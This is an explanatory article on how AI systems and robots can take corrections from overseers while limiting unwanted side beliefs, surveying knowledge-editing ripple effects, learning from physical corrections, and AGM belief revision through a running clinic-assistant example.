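# How AI systems can take corrections from overseers without acquiring unwanted side beliefs

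## What a correction should and should not change

A correction is a signal from an overseer that something an AI system believes or does is wrong. It may also include the right answer. The overseer is the person or automated process with the authority to correct the system. Correcting one belief should usually change some of the system's other beliefs, but it should leave the great majority as they were. Philosophers have studied where that boundary lies since the 1970s under the name of belief revision, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces this history. Computer scientists ran into the same problem when they began to change individual facts in trained neural networks.

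Suppose a clinic's AI assistant tells patients that the clinic closes at 18:00 on weekdays, and the practice manager, who oversees the assistant, corrects the time to 17:00. The assistant's belief about the closing time should change, but it is less obvious what else should. "Belief" here means a stable disposition to answer and act as if something were true. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a network can have beliefs in any fuller sense.

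### Four kinds of effect

Some further changes, called entailed effects, follow from a correction with certainty. If the clinic sees patients only while it is open, it has no 17:30 appointments, and the assistant should stop offering them. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test set of 5,000 edits built around such consequences. In its opening example, the footballer Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, which also changes the league he plays in and perhaps the country he lives in. The number of consequences varies a lot from one edit to another. If a system came to believe that Rome is in France, it would also have to place the Colosseum in France and reconsider what language Romans speak, whereas giving the musician Prince an extra sibling affects little outside his family.

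Cohen and colleagues call these consequences ripple effects and want a system to show them. But *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses the same phrase for the damage to other facts that an editing method should eliminate. "Propagation" is a less ambiguous word for the spread of a correction to the beliefs that should follow from it.

Other effects are only probable. The clinic's staff probably leave earlier now, but a receptionist may stay until 18:00 to finish the paperwork. So the assistant should raise its credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that nobody will pick up the phone at 17:45, without becoming certain of it. It is hard to know how far to raise it. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a newly discovered species. Learning that it is a vertebrate should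 shift one's credence that it is venomous, but most people do not know by how much, and experts could reasonably disagree. If the experts' estimates fell into two distinct groups, the average would not represent the view of either group.

The clinic's address doesn't depend on its closing time, so correcting the closing time should not change the address. But the address is vulnerable because both facts are about the clinic. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) builds its tests around such closely related facts. When the edit is a new US president, the first lady changes as well, but the country's capital, currency, language and continent must not. Someone checking the clinic's assistant should therefore ask for the address and phone number before asking an unrelated question, such as who wrote *The Tempest*.

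The remaining effects are on the assistant's beliefs about itself and the overseer. It may conclude from being corrected that its timetable is out of date, and from the manager's four-word message that she wants short answers. Neither belief follows from the fact that the clinic closes at 17:00.

### When a side belief is justified

A correction should change the corrected belief and whatever certainly or probably follows from it. In the clinic example, the system should learn the new closing time, conclude that 17:30 appointments are no longer available, and become more confident that the staff have gone home. A side belief is any other belief or disposition that changes because of the correction. It is unwanted when the correction gives no good reason for the change.

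Some side beliefs do have good reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns from a knowledgeable friend that the book is a historical novel. The friend has said nothing about Cleopatra's children, but the reader should stop relying on the book for either claim. Similarly, the clinic's assistant could have taken all its opening hours from one sheet. If that sheet turns out to be last year's, the Saturday hours are in doubt too. If the assistant changed only the weekday closing time, it would keep giving out the sheet's other hours with full confidence.

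"Change nothing else" is therefore the wrong goal, and robotics researchers reached the same view from a different starting point. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that when a person pushes a robot away, the robot should change its current movement and also treat the push as evidence of what the person prefers in general. If the person has to push it away from the same vase every morning, the robot has not learned from the corrections. This is consistent with the principle of minimal change, on which a revision should alter the prior state no more than the new information requires, because new information sometimes requires a large change.

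The doubt about Saturday is justified if the assistant relied on an old sheet, because anything else on it could also be out of date, but not if the sheet had a single misprint. The manager's message, "we close at 17:00", is compatible with both. Hase and colleagues raise a related complaint about research on model editing, which means changing a network's weights so that it gives a new answer about a particular fact. A typical edit request pairs the prompt "The Space Needle is in" with the answer "London", without the source, evidence or surrounding conversation that people use to decide which other beliefs a new claim should change.

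The source of a correction also matters because a clinic wants its assistant to be corrigible, meaning that it cooperates when its overseers correct, modify or shut it down, but does not want it to adopt a new closing time because a patient typed one in. Hase and colleagues note that tests of model editing do not distinguish the requests a system should accept from the false ones it should reject.

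### Too little propagation and too little locality

A correction can change too little or too much. If it doesn't propagate far enough, the assistant may tell a patient that closing time is 17:00 and then book the same patient in for 17:30. Locality is the degree to which unrelated beliefs and behaviour stay as they were. When it is too low, the assistant may start to say that the pharmacy next door also closes at 17:00, or get the address wrong. Researchers who edit networks measure both propagation and locality. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "locality" in this sense and "portability" for propagation to aliases of the subject, causal consequences and reversed statements of the fact.

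Hase and colleagues found an unusually clear case of a correction changing too little. They trained a small language model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world in which some facts made others more likely. A person's place of education, for example, made certain occupations more probable. They also fitted a statistical model to the same data to calculate the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign after each edit. Then they edited the network and looked at cases where a second fact about the same person should have changed too. The network always gave the edited fact correctly, and its answers about other people hardly changed, but it gave the ideal reasoner's new answer for the second fact in only 1% of cases. A large model may well do better, a possibility Hase and colleagues raise, since the network had only 83 million weights and the experiment used one editing method.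 But a tester who checked only the corrected fact and the facts about other people would have missed this failure.

Results from pretrained models show the same pattern, but less strongly. *SUIT* (2025) reports scores for several editing methods on 100 edits from Cohen and colleagues' test set, all about well-known subjects. Three of the measures are relevant here. The first covers logical consequences of an edit. For example, if Nicholas is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Nicholas's. The second tests whether existing answers survive when the edit adds a new one, so that Prince keeps the siblings he already had. The third covers other facts about the same subject, such as who Prince's mother is.

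| Editing method | Logical consequences | Existing answers kept | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.210 | 1.000 | 0.597 |
| MEMIT | 0.188 | 0.074 | 0.220 |

AlphaEdit kept every existing answer but missed about four in five logical consequences. MEMIT did badly on both measures, which is evidence against a simple trade-off between preserving existing answers and carrying a correction through to its consequences. The exact numbers deserve some caution because the sample is small and the comparison comes from researchers promoting a rival method.

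*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a trade-off when editing systems that take both images and text. Methods that carried an edit over to new wordings and new pictures of the same thing tended to disturb unrelated answers more. One method, GRACE, left unrelated answers almost untouched but could barely recognise the edited fact in another form. Propagation to related knowledge was poor, at 7 to 28% across all methods and models. Protecting unrelated facts and updating related ones seem to be separate problems, and the tested methods did worse on the second.

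### How a correction reaches the system

The manager has several ways to correct the assistant. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists four common types of feedback: labels, rewards, demonstrations and comparisons between two outputs. Jeon and colleagues give a longer list that includes spoken or written language, physical corrections and switching the robot off. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses "corrective feedback" only for when a person improves on the system's imperfect behaviour, either explicitly, by naming a better action, or implicitly, by pushing a robot into the right position. Changing a network's weights directly is also a form of correction, although it hardly counts as communication.

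| Channel | At the clinic | What the system gets |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The manager writes "we close at 17:00" | Words, plus any reason she gives |
| Physical push | A nurse pushes a delivery robot away from a locked door | A new position, with no explanation |
| Reward or label | The manager marks the answer "18:00" as wrong | A verdict on one answer, often without the right one |
| Training examples | A developer trains the assistant on questions whose answer is 17:00 | Questions paired with answers |
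| Direct weight edit | An engineer calculates new weights that produce "17:00" | A finished change, with nothing to interpret |

How a correction is delivered affects how much the system can work out about what else to revise. A message can include its own limits ("only on weekdays, Saturday is unchanged"), which the assistant can use when deciding what else to change. A negative rating on one answer doesn't show whether the time, the tone or the length was wrong. When the correction is made through training examples or weight edits, what else changes depends heavily on how the network stores what it has learned.

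### Weights, gradient descent and fine-tuning

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes a number on. A language model, the kind of network behind the clinic's assistant, uses this arithmetic to turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The network computes the answer "18:00" this way and has no entry that reads "closing time: 18:00".

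Developers arrive at the weights through training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the basic idea: when the network makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections so that it does better. The standard way to do this is gradient descent. Developers first choose a loss, L, a number that measures how wrong an output is. For the clinic it could be the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to "17:00", which shrinks as that probability rises. The gradient, ∇L, lists for each weight how quickly the loss would grow if that weight increased slightly. The algorithm then moves every weight a small step the other way:

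new weights = old weights − η∇L

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. One step usually changes a great many weights by tiny amounts.

Developers first pre-train a language model on enormous amounts of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples contain the answers developers want. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalised outputs less likely, and the reward can come from human judgements. Correcting an assistant by training example or by reward therefore means applying more steps of gradient descent to weights that already support everything else it does.

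Those weights do not divide neatly into beliefs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the idea that a network can spread one concept over many units to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, argue that one neuron must also serve several facts. Their example is Gemma-2 2B, a small language model trained on about 2 trillion fragments of text. It has 26 layers with 9,216 of the relevant neurons in each, a little under 240,000 in total, and has probably learned more facts than that. A single fact can also activate 20 or more neurons. When Chen and colleagues silenced one highly active neuron for a fact, the probability of the right answer fell by only about a fifth. A popular explanation, superposition, is that networks give each concept its own combination of neurons and so fit in more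 concepts than they have neurons. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis.

The consequence for corrections takes one line of calculus. Let A be the question about closing time and B any other question, such as the clinic's address. After one small step of training on A, the loss on B changes by approximately

−η(∇L_A · ∇L_B)

If the two questions depend on entirely separate weights, the product is zero and correcting the closing time leaves the answer about the address unchanged. If the same adjustments help both answers, the correction also improves the answer about the address. If the adjustments that fix the closing time work against the address, that answer gets worse. The formula does not account for whether the address follows from the closing time.

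*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) tested a version of this idea using the cosine similarity between the gradients of two facts, which is the same product adjusted for the gradients' lengths. This similarity strongly indicated how likely an edit to one fact was to spread to the other. Facts with similar gradients changed together even when they were logically unrelated or contradictory, including when one negated the other. In the clinic example, training the assistant to complete "the clinic closes at" with "17:00" could also make "17:00" a likelier ending for "the clinic does not close at".

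## Working out what the overseer meant to correct

Before a system can decide how far a correction should spread, it has to work out what the overseer wanted to change. This is easier to study in a robot arm with two or three adjustable weights than in a language model with billions.

### A push as evidence

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee to a table, and its owner pushes it down because it is holding the cup too high. Under impedance control, the most common way to handle such contact, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when she lets go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the push as evidence of what she prefers, as Jeon and colleagues do, so the robot revises its objective and replans the rest of the movement.

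In their model, the robot scores each possible path with a reward, which is a weighted sum of features:

R = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

Each feature, Φ, measures one property of the path, such as how close the cup stays to the table. Its weight, θ, represents how much the owner cares about that property. The robot knows the features but has to guess the weights, and it follows the path that scores highest under its current guess. Each weight has a known meaning, unlike the weights in a neural network, so it is easy to see which of the robot's beliefs about its owner a push has changed.

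A push lasts only a moment, but the robot needs a whole path to compare with its own. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, keeping both ends fixed, and treats the result as the path the owner would have preferred. It then subtracts the features of the planned path from those of the preferred path to get ΔΦ, the change the push made. The owner may not have intended all of that change. It is hard to push down on a seven-joint arm without also twisting it, so when she tries to lower the cup she may also tilt it.

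### Updating every weight or only one

To get from ΔΦ to new weights, Losey and colleagues assume that people are roughly rational. The more a correction improves the path by a person's own standards, the likelier she is to make it, with a penalty for effort. They also assume that her true weights are probably close to the robot's current guess, θ̂. For a single push, the best new weights are the ones that maximise

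θ · ΔΦ − ‖θ − θ̂‖² / 2α

The first term grows when the weights make the owner's path look better than the robot's. The second is a penalty for moving away from the old weights, which makes it a numerical version of minimal change. A larger α makes the penalty weaker. Setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives the all-at-once rule:

new weight = old weight + α × change in that feature

So α is also the step size. The penalty keeps the total change small but doesn't confine it to one belief. Every feature the push altered gets a new weight, whether or not the owner meant to alter it.

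The one-at-a-time rule also assumes that a person means to correct only one feature with each push, although she may correct a different one a moment later. Working out exactly which feature she meant would take too long during a movement, so Losey and colleagues choose the feature that changed the most and update only its weight, by the same amount as before. They scale the features to have equal sensitivity, since otherwise the largest change might only reflect the choice of units.

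In this example, the step size is 1. The table feature is higher when the cup is closer to the table, and the cup feature is higher when the cup is more upright. At first, the robot's objective gives positive weight to the cup feature and none to the table feature.

| | Table weight | Cup weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0 | 1.0 |
| Change in the feature | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| After the all-at-once update | 0.6 | 0.8 |
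| After the one-at-a-time update | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The robot learns to carry the cup lower under both rules, but under the all-at-once rule it also learns to give less weight to keeping the coffee upright. This is an unwanted side belief if the tilt was an accident.

Losey and colleagues first compared the rules on simulated people. When the simulated person corrected the robot perfectly, the rules gave the same result. They then simulated a person whose corrections were noisy and who tended to pull the cup towards their own body while trying to lower it. This person had to correct the all-at-once robot at 5.24 timesteps on average and the one-at-a-time robot at 3.56. The person needed some of the extra corrections to undo what the robot had learned by accident.

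### What happened with real people

In a preliminary study with ten participants, Losey and colleagues tested whether it was worthwhile for a robot to learn from pushes. Participants pushed the learning robot with less force and for less time than one that used only impedance control. They rated the learning robot's understanding of the task at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other robot, but didn't find it more predictable.

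Twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, took part in the main comparison of the two rules. Each used both rules on two tasks. In one task, only the robot's table weight was wrong, so it carried the cup too far above the table. In the other, both weights were wrong, so it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers chose the correct objective and showed participants the robot's initial path and the desired one. They also explained which rule the robot was using, but did not tell participants to correct one thing at a time.

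The table shows how one-at-a-time learning did relative to all-at-once learning.

| Measure | Only the table weight wrong | Both weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Match between final and correct weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | Better | Better |
| Table distance on the final learned path | Worse | Better |

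The one-at-a-time rule was clearly better when both weights were wrong. When only the table weight was wrong, the rule protected the correct cup weight, but the robot learned the table distance less well. Participants thought the one-at-a-time robot was better at updating what they wanted it to update and left them less to undo, but they did not feel more successful at teaching it. The rule made no significant difference to how long or how hard they pushed, and it had no significant overall effect on the quality of the path the arm followed.

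Losey and colleagues suggest that one-at-a-time learning helps more as the teaching task gets more complex. Part of this pattern may arise because, for the same series of pushes, the one-at-a-time robot makes only some of the updates that the all-at-once robot makes. It therefore has fewer chances to damage the cup weight, but also fewer chances to improve the table weight. Two tasks and twelve people are too few to show which effect would be larger in ordinary use, where a robot might have dozens of features.

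### When the robot lacks the right feature

Both rules work only if what the owner cares about is on the robot's list of features. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe what can happen when it isn't. A woman pushes the robot's arm away because it is too close to her body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but her push also brings the cup nearer to the table, so the robot learns to stay near the table. The one-at-a-time rule does not solve this, because the robot always picks a feature from its list.

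Their remedy is to learn less from a push that no known feature explains, and they use wasted effort to detect one. Someone who wants the cup lower would normally push straight down. If she pushes mostly sideways and the cup drops a little, she probably wanted something else. The robot calculates u\*, the gentlest push that would have produced the same change in a known feature, and compares it with her actual push, u:

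β̂ = k / 2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)

Here k is the number of joints the push acts on, which was seven for the robot arm. Suppose the person's push has a squared size of 10. If the gentlest equivalent push has a squared size of 9, β̂ is 3.5 and the person's push was an efficient way to change that feature. If the gentlest equivalent has a squared size of 1, β̂ is only about 0.4.

To interpret this number, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes whose purpose they knew. Pushes aimed at a feature the robot had were significantly more efficient than pushes aimed at one it lacked. From these recordings the robot can estimate the probability that a new push is relevant to its features. It then shrinks the update accordingly:

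new weight = old weight + α × w × change in that feature

The factor w lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the probability of relevance. When w is 1, the update is the same as in the all-at-once rule, and when w is 0, the robot learns nothing. If w is 0.1, a change of 0.6 in the table feature moves the table weight by 0.06.

Twelve people tried this on four tasks. The robot carried the cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks it had no feature representing the error. In those tasks, the cautious robot's path was significantly closer to the desired one than that of a robot using the all-at-once rule. When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference, so the caution seems to have done little harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot.

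Learning less keeps the robot from forming a false belief, but it still doesn't know that the woman wants more space. Bobu and colleagues say that the robot should ideally identify the missing feature and add it. A low β̂ is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the robot lacks the feature or that the person pushed clumsily. The robot could mostly ignore a good correction because the person had to reach for the arm from an awkward angle.

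### Several pushes with one purpose

A single push can mislead a robot even when the push is efficient and the robot has every relevant feature. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time. Her first push moves one arm towards the correct side, which squeezes the bag, and her second moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. If the robot considers only the first push, she seems not to mind a squashed bag.

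The one-at-a-time rule could do especially badly here. Suppose each push improves the "correct side" feature by 0.5, while the bag-shape feature falls by 0.6 with the first push and rises by 0.6 with the second. If the robot does not replan between pushes, it updates only the bag-shape weight, first down and then back up, so it learns nothing about where to put the bag from two sensible corrections.

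Li and colleagues instead have the robot score the whole sequence of pushes. For each candidate set of weights, the robot adds up the reward of the path after each push, counting later paths more heavily, and subtracts the person's total effort. It then compares this score with the best anyone could have achieved under those weights with the same number of pushes. A candidate is likely if the person came close to that best score. The temporary squeeze is then weak evidence against caring about the bag, because nobody who could push only one arm at a time would have avoided it entirely.

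In a test with nine participants and two real robot arms, this method identified the right objective 82% of the time. Treating the pushes as independent gave 31%, and looking only at the final path gave 53%. The robot had three candidate objectives, so 31% is about what guessing would give. In a simpler simulation with one robot, the final path was about as informative as the full sequence of pushes, presumably because a person can correct one robot's path almost completely.

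### Using words to set the scope

People can also say what they mean while they push. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine the two signals in a semi-autonomous car. A driver steers away from a traffic cone and says, for example, "Stay away from the cones!" The steering also changes the car's position in its lane and its distance from a puddle, but the words concern only the cones. One language model marks the features that the words are about. Another proposes a change, μ, for each of those weights and estimates how confident it is. The update for each weight is

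new weight = old weight + (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

Λ measures how strongly a weight resists change, and it is high for features the driver didn't mention. When the language model is confident about μ, σ² is small and a mentioned weight moves by roughly μ. When the language model is unsure, σ² is large and the weight moves by roughly ΔΦ/Λ, which is the all-at-once rule with a separate step size for each feature.

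To apply the same formula to the coffee cup, suppose the owner says "lower" as she pushes, the language model has no confident proposal for μ, and Λ is 1 for the table weight and 100 for the cup weight. The table weight then rises by 0.6 and the cup weight falls by only 0.002, which is almost the one-at-a-time result. But because her words determine which feature to change, this method would keep the cup weight nearly unchanged even if her push had tilted the cup more than it lowered it.

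In a simulated road scene with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 with steering alone, 0.30 when the words only selected the relevant features, and 0.08 with the full method. In a simulated robot-arm task, selecting the features barely helped (0.100 against 0.102 for pushes alone), while the full method reduced the error to 0.044. Knowing which features a correction is about can therefore be less useful than knowing how much to change them. With 15 non-expert drivers, the full method learned more accurately than either steering or words alone. Some drivers said things like "move to the right lane", which matched none of the car's features, and the system then relied more on the steering.

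A verbal correction can also apply beyond the object it mentions, and it can add something missing from the robot's list of features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses a language model to edit that list. When an owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds a feature for distance from the laptop, broadens it to all electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a wooden bowl. The robot then has good reason to change its behaviour around the owner's phone, which she didn't mention but coffee would also damage.

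FLEX scored at least 0.91 in each of seven small navigation tests, where 1 is ideal behaviour. A method that could only add features scored 0.59 on the test that required broadening an existing one. Asking the same language model to rewrite the whole feature list gave erratic scores, from 0.64 to 0.99. Twelve people who typed their own corrections also rated FLEX higher for understanding their intent than methods that could only add or only remove features.

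But the researchers chose the preferences that participants taught, and all of them were common sense: keep coffee away from electronics, candles away from paper, and bowling balls away from glass. The paper acknowledges that FLEX breaks down when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. If the owner wanted the robot to avoid one particular laptop because she had borrowed it, FLEX could still make the robot avoid every phone and calculator on the table.

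The system in *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious about scope. It is built for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit software. When a user corrects the agent, a separate learner decides whether the correction applies to the current task only, to one project or to future work in general. The learner records any conditions and exceptions, and it has to base each rule on the user's own words. If the meaning or scope is still unclear, the rule stays inactive. This should limit what *RLVF* (2024) calls overgeneralization, where a language model applies feedback to prompts for which it isn't relevant. However, a user who meant a vague correction to apply everywhere may have to repeat it.

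### One push, three possible meanings

To make a narrow update, a system has to assume something about the overseer that it cannot confirm from the change in the features. In the coffee example, the owner's push raised the table feature by 0.6 and lowered the cup feature by 0.2. The owner could have had at least three reasons for pushing. Each pair below gives the table weight and then the cup weight.

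| What the owner wanted | Update that fits | All-at-once | One-at-a-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lower cup, with the tilt an accident | (0.6, 1.0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.0) |
| A lower cup and a slight tilt | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.0) |
| More space, which is not on the robot's list | (0, 1.0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.0) |

The one-at-a-time rule is right only if the owner tilted the cup by accident. If she wanted the tilt, the robot will keep the cup too upright and she will have to push again, which is a nuisance but easy to notice. If she wanted more space, the robot learns to prefer low cups under either rule, and she may not find out until it carries something else.

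Even when the overseer wants to change only one thing, the robot can pick the wrong one. Suppose she tries to lower the cup but twists the arm badly, so the table feature rises by 0.2 and the cup feature falls by 0.6. The all-at-once rule gives a table weight of 0.2 and a cup weight of 0.4, so the robot at least learns something about the height. The one-at-a-time rule gives 0 and 0.4, so the robot puts much less weight on avoiding spills and still carries the cup too high.

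## Revising an explicit set of beliefs

Once a system has worked out what its overseer meant, it has to decide which of its other beliefs should change. This is easiest to study when the beliefs are a list of sentences. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of how such a list should change, now called AGM after their initials. In AGM, a sentence is either on the list or not, with no degrees of belief.

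Suppose the clinic's assistant stores three sentences:

- c: The clinic closes at 18:00 on weekdays.
- s ↔ c: Patients can book the 17:30 slot (s) if, and only if, the clinic closes at 18:00.
- d: The clinic closes at 13:00 on Saturdays.

For simplicity, suppose that 17:00 and 18:00 are the only possible weekday closing times. The manager's correction, "we close at 17:00", is then ¬c, or "not c".

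### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM represents beliefs as a logically closed set, K, which contains everything that follows from its members. The assistant's set therefore contains s, although nobody stored it. There are three ways to change K:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and whatever now follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other sentences that p no longer follows.
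- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

Expansion can't handle the manager's correction, because K + ¬c would contain both c and ¬c, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. The Levi identity, after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision from the other two operations:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

For the clinic, this means K ∗ ¬c = (K ÷ c) + ¬c. The assistant first stops believing that the clinic closes at 18:00 and then adds that it closes at 17:00. The contraction is the hard part because s and the booking rule together imply c, so the assistant must also give up at least one of them.

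### What the postulates leave open

AGM sets out requirements, called postulates, that any rational revision should meet. One is that the result should itself be logically closed. The other basic postulates are:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The system believes the correction |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | It adds nothing beyond the correction and what follows from it together with the old beliefs |
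| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the correction contradicts nothing, the system drops nothing |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | A coherent correction never leaves a contradiction |
| Extensionality | If p ↔ q is a logical truth, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Equivalent wordings have the same effect |

Inclusion and vacuity don't protect against unwanted side beliefs when a correction contradicts an existing belief. In that case K + p contains every sentence, so inclusion rules nothing out, and vacuity doesn't apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a revision that meets all the postulates but keeps only the correction and its logical consequences. An assistant that worked this way would learn that the clinic closes at 17:00 and forget the Saturday hours.

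Possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be, show how much freedom is left. The assistant's three simple facts (c, s and d) are compatible with four worlds in which the clinic closes at 17:00:

| 17:30 slot | Saturday closing time | Simple facts that change | Stored sentences that become false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookable | 13:00 | 1 | 2 |
| Not bookable | 13:00 | 2 | 1 |
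| Bookable | Not 13:00 | 2 | 3 |
| Not bookable | Not 13:00 | 3 | 2 |

The assistant may keep any one or more of these four worlds as possible, and it believes whatever is true in all the worlds it keeps, so there are fifteen permissible revisions. If it keeps all four, it forgets everything but the new closing time. If it keeps only one, it has an opinion on everything, which is too confident when the correction leaves some questions open.

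The principle of changing as little as possible doesn't settle the choice either, because we must first decide what to count. If we count simple facts, the smallest change is to keep offering the 17:30 slot even though the clinic closes at 17:00. If we count stored sentences, the smallest change is to withdraw the slot, which is the right answer here.

### Putting beliefs in order

In AGM, a ranking of the system's beliefs determines which ones it gives up. Gärdenfors proposed ranking them by epistemic entrenchment, meaning how useful they are in inquiry or deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. He thought laws of nature should generally outrank single facts because laws explain more. If the assistant's booking rule outranks its belief that the 17:30 slot is bookable, the assistant keeps the rule and gives up that belief.

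Adam Grove instead ranked possible worlds by how close they are to the system's current beliefs. After a correction, the system keeps the closest worlds in which the correction is true. Grove's method and entrenchment produce the same class of revisions, so choosing between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

Neither method provides the ordering. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, point out that the theory gives little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. They add that exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case, so large systems often have to approximate it. An engineer could order a few booking rules by hand, but ordering everything an assistant knows about a clinic is much harder.

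The belief set also omits the ordering of beliefs by strength. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, consider someone who believes both p and q and then learns that at least one of them is false. She should give up whichever she believed less strongly, but the set {p, q} doesn't record which one that is. They therefore think it is a mistake to treat revision as depending only on the old beliefs and the new sentence, unless the beliefs include how strongly she holds each one.

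### Keeping a record of reasons

A logically closed set also doesn't record which beliefs depend on which. In the clinic example, K contains c, s and the rule "s if and only if c". Someone who stored c and s as two separate facts would have the same closed set, because the rule is true whenever c and s are both true.

A belief base avoids this by containing only the beliefs that the system holds independently. Everything else is derived, and disappears when its support does. Two assistants can then give the same answers before a correction and different ones afterwards:

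| Stored sentences | After "we close at 17:00" |
|---|---|
| c, s ↔ c, d | Withdraws the 17:30 slot |
| c, s, d | Keeps offering the 17:30 slot |

The assistant in the second row may once have worked out from the closing time that 17:30 was bookable, then saved the conclusion without its reason. It still holds that conclusion after losing the fact that supported it, and is not logically required to drop it. Computer scientists were working on this problem before AGM. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems, from 1979, were programs that tracked which beliefs still had support.

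A good record can also support a wider change, as in the earlier case of the out-of-date hours sheet. Suppose the assistant stores "the sheet is current", "if the sheet is current, weekday closing is 18:00" and "if the sheet is current, Saturday closing is 13:00". To accept a correction to the weekday time, it has to give up one of the first two sentences. The Saturday time loses its support only if the assistant gives up "the sheet is current". The belief base makes this choice explicit, but the assistant still needs an ordering of its beliefs to decide which sentence to give up.

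Without such a record, even a rule designed to protect unrelated beliefs can fail. Rohit Parikh and others have proposed adding a relevance condition to AGM. It usually works by dividing the belief set into parts that share no elementary sentences, then leaving unchanged any part that the correction doesn't concern. This protects the Saturday hours. But the assistant's closed set is equivalent to c, s and d, so it divides into three separate parts. The condition would therefore also protect the belief about the 17:30 slot, which should change.

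Closed sets can also bring back beliefs that a system had good reason to abandon. AGM contraction satisfies a postulate called recovery, under which removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything lost in the removal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. She learns that he is not known to be a criminal and gives up both beliefs. Later she learns that he is a shoplifter, and so a criminal after all. Under recovery, she must again believe that he is a mass murderer, because her closed set still contains the sentence "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer", which a belief base would not have stored.

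Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco developed severe withdrawal, an alternative for closed sets that does not obey recovery. It has its own locality problem, because for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, there is at least one that the system cannot give up without also losing the other. Either the assistant loses the clinic's address when it gives up the closing time, or it loses the closing time when it gives up the address.

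### Several corrections in a row

AGM describes a single revision, but overseers correct systems repeatedly and sometimes change their minds. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates for revising by p and then by q. In the table, ⊢ means "implies" and ⊬ means "does not imply".

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If q ⊢ p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q | A more specific correction makes the earlier one redundant |
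| DP2 | If q ⊢ ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q | A correction that contradicts the earlier one cancels its effects |
| DP3 | If K ∗ q ⊢ p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q ⊢ p | If q alone would lead to belief in p, learning p first does not prevent that |
| DP4 | If K ∗ q ⊬ ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q ⊬ ¬p | If q alone would not lead the system to reject p, learning p first does not make it do so |

The idea behind them is that learning p should only move the worlds where p is true relative to the worlds where p is false, without changing the order within either group.

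*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) proves that these postulates rule out the revision that deletes everything but the correction. Suppose the manager writes "17:00" and then "sorry, it was 18:00 after all". Under DP2, the assistant should return to its original beliefs, including the Saturday hours. An assistant that deleted everything else after the first message would have only the closing time left after the second.

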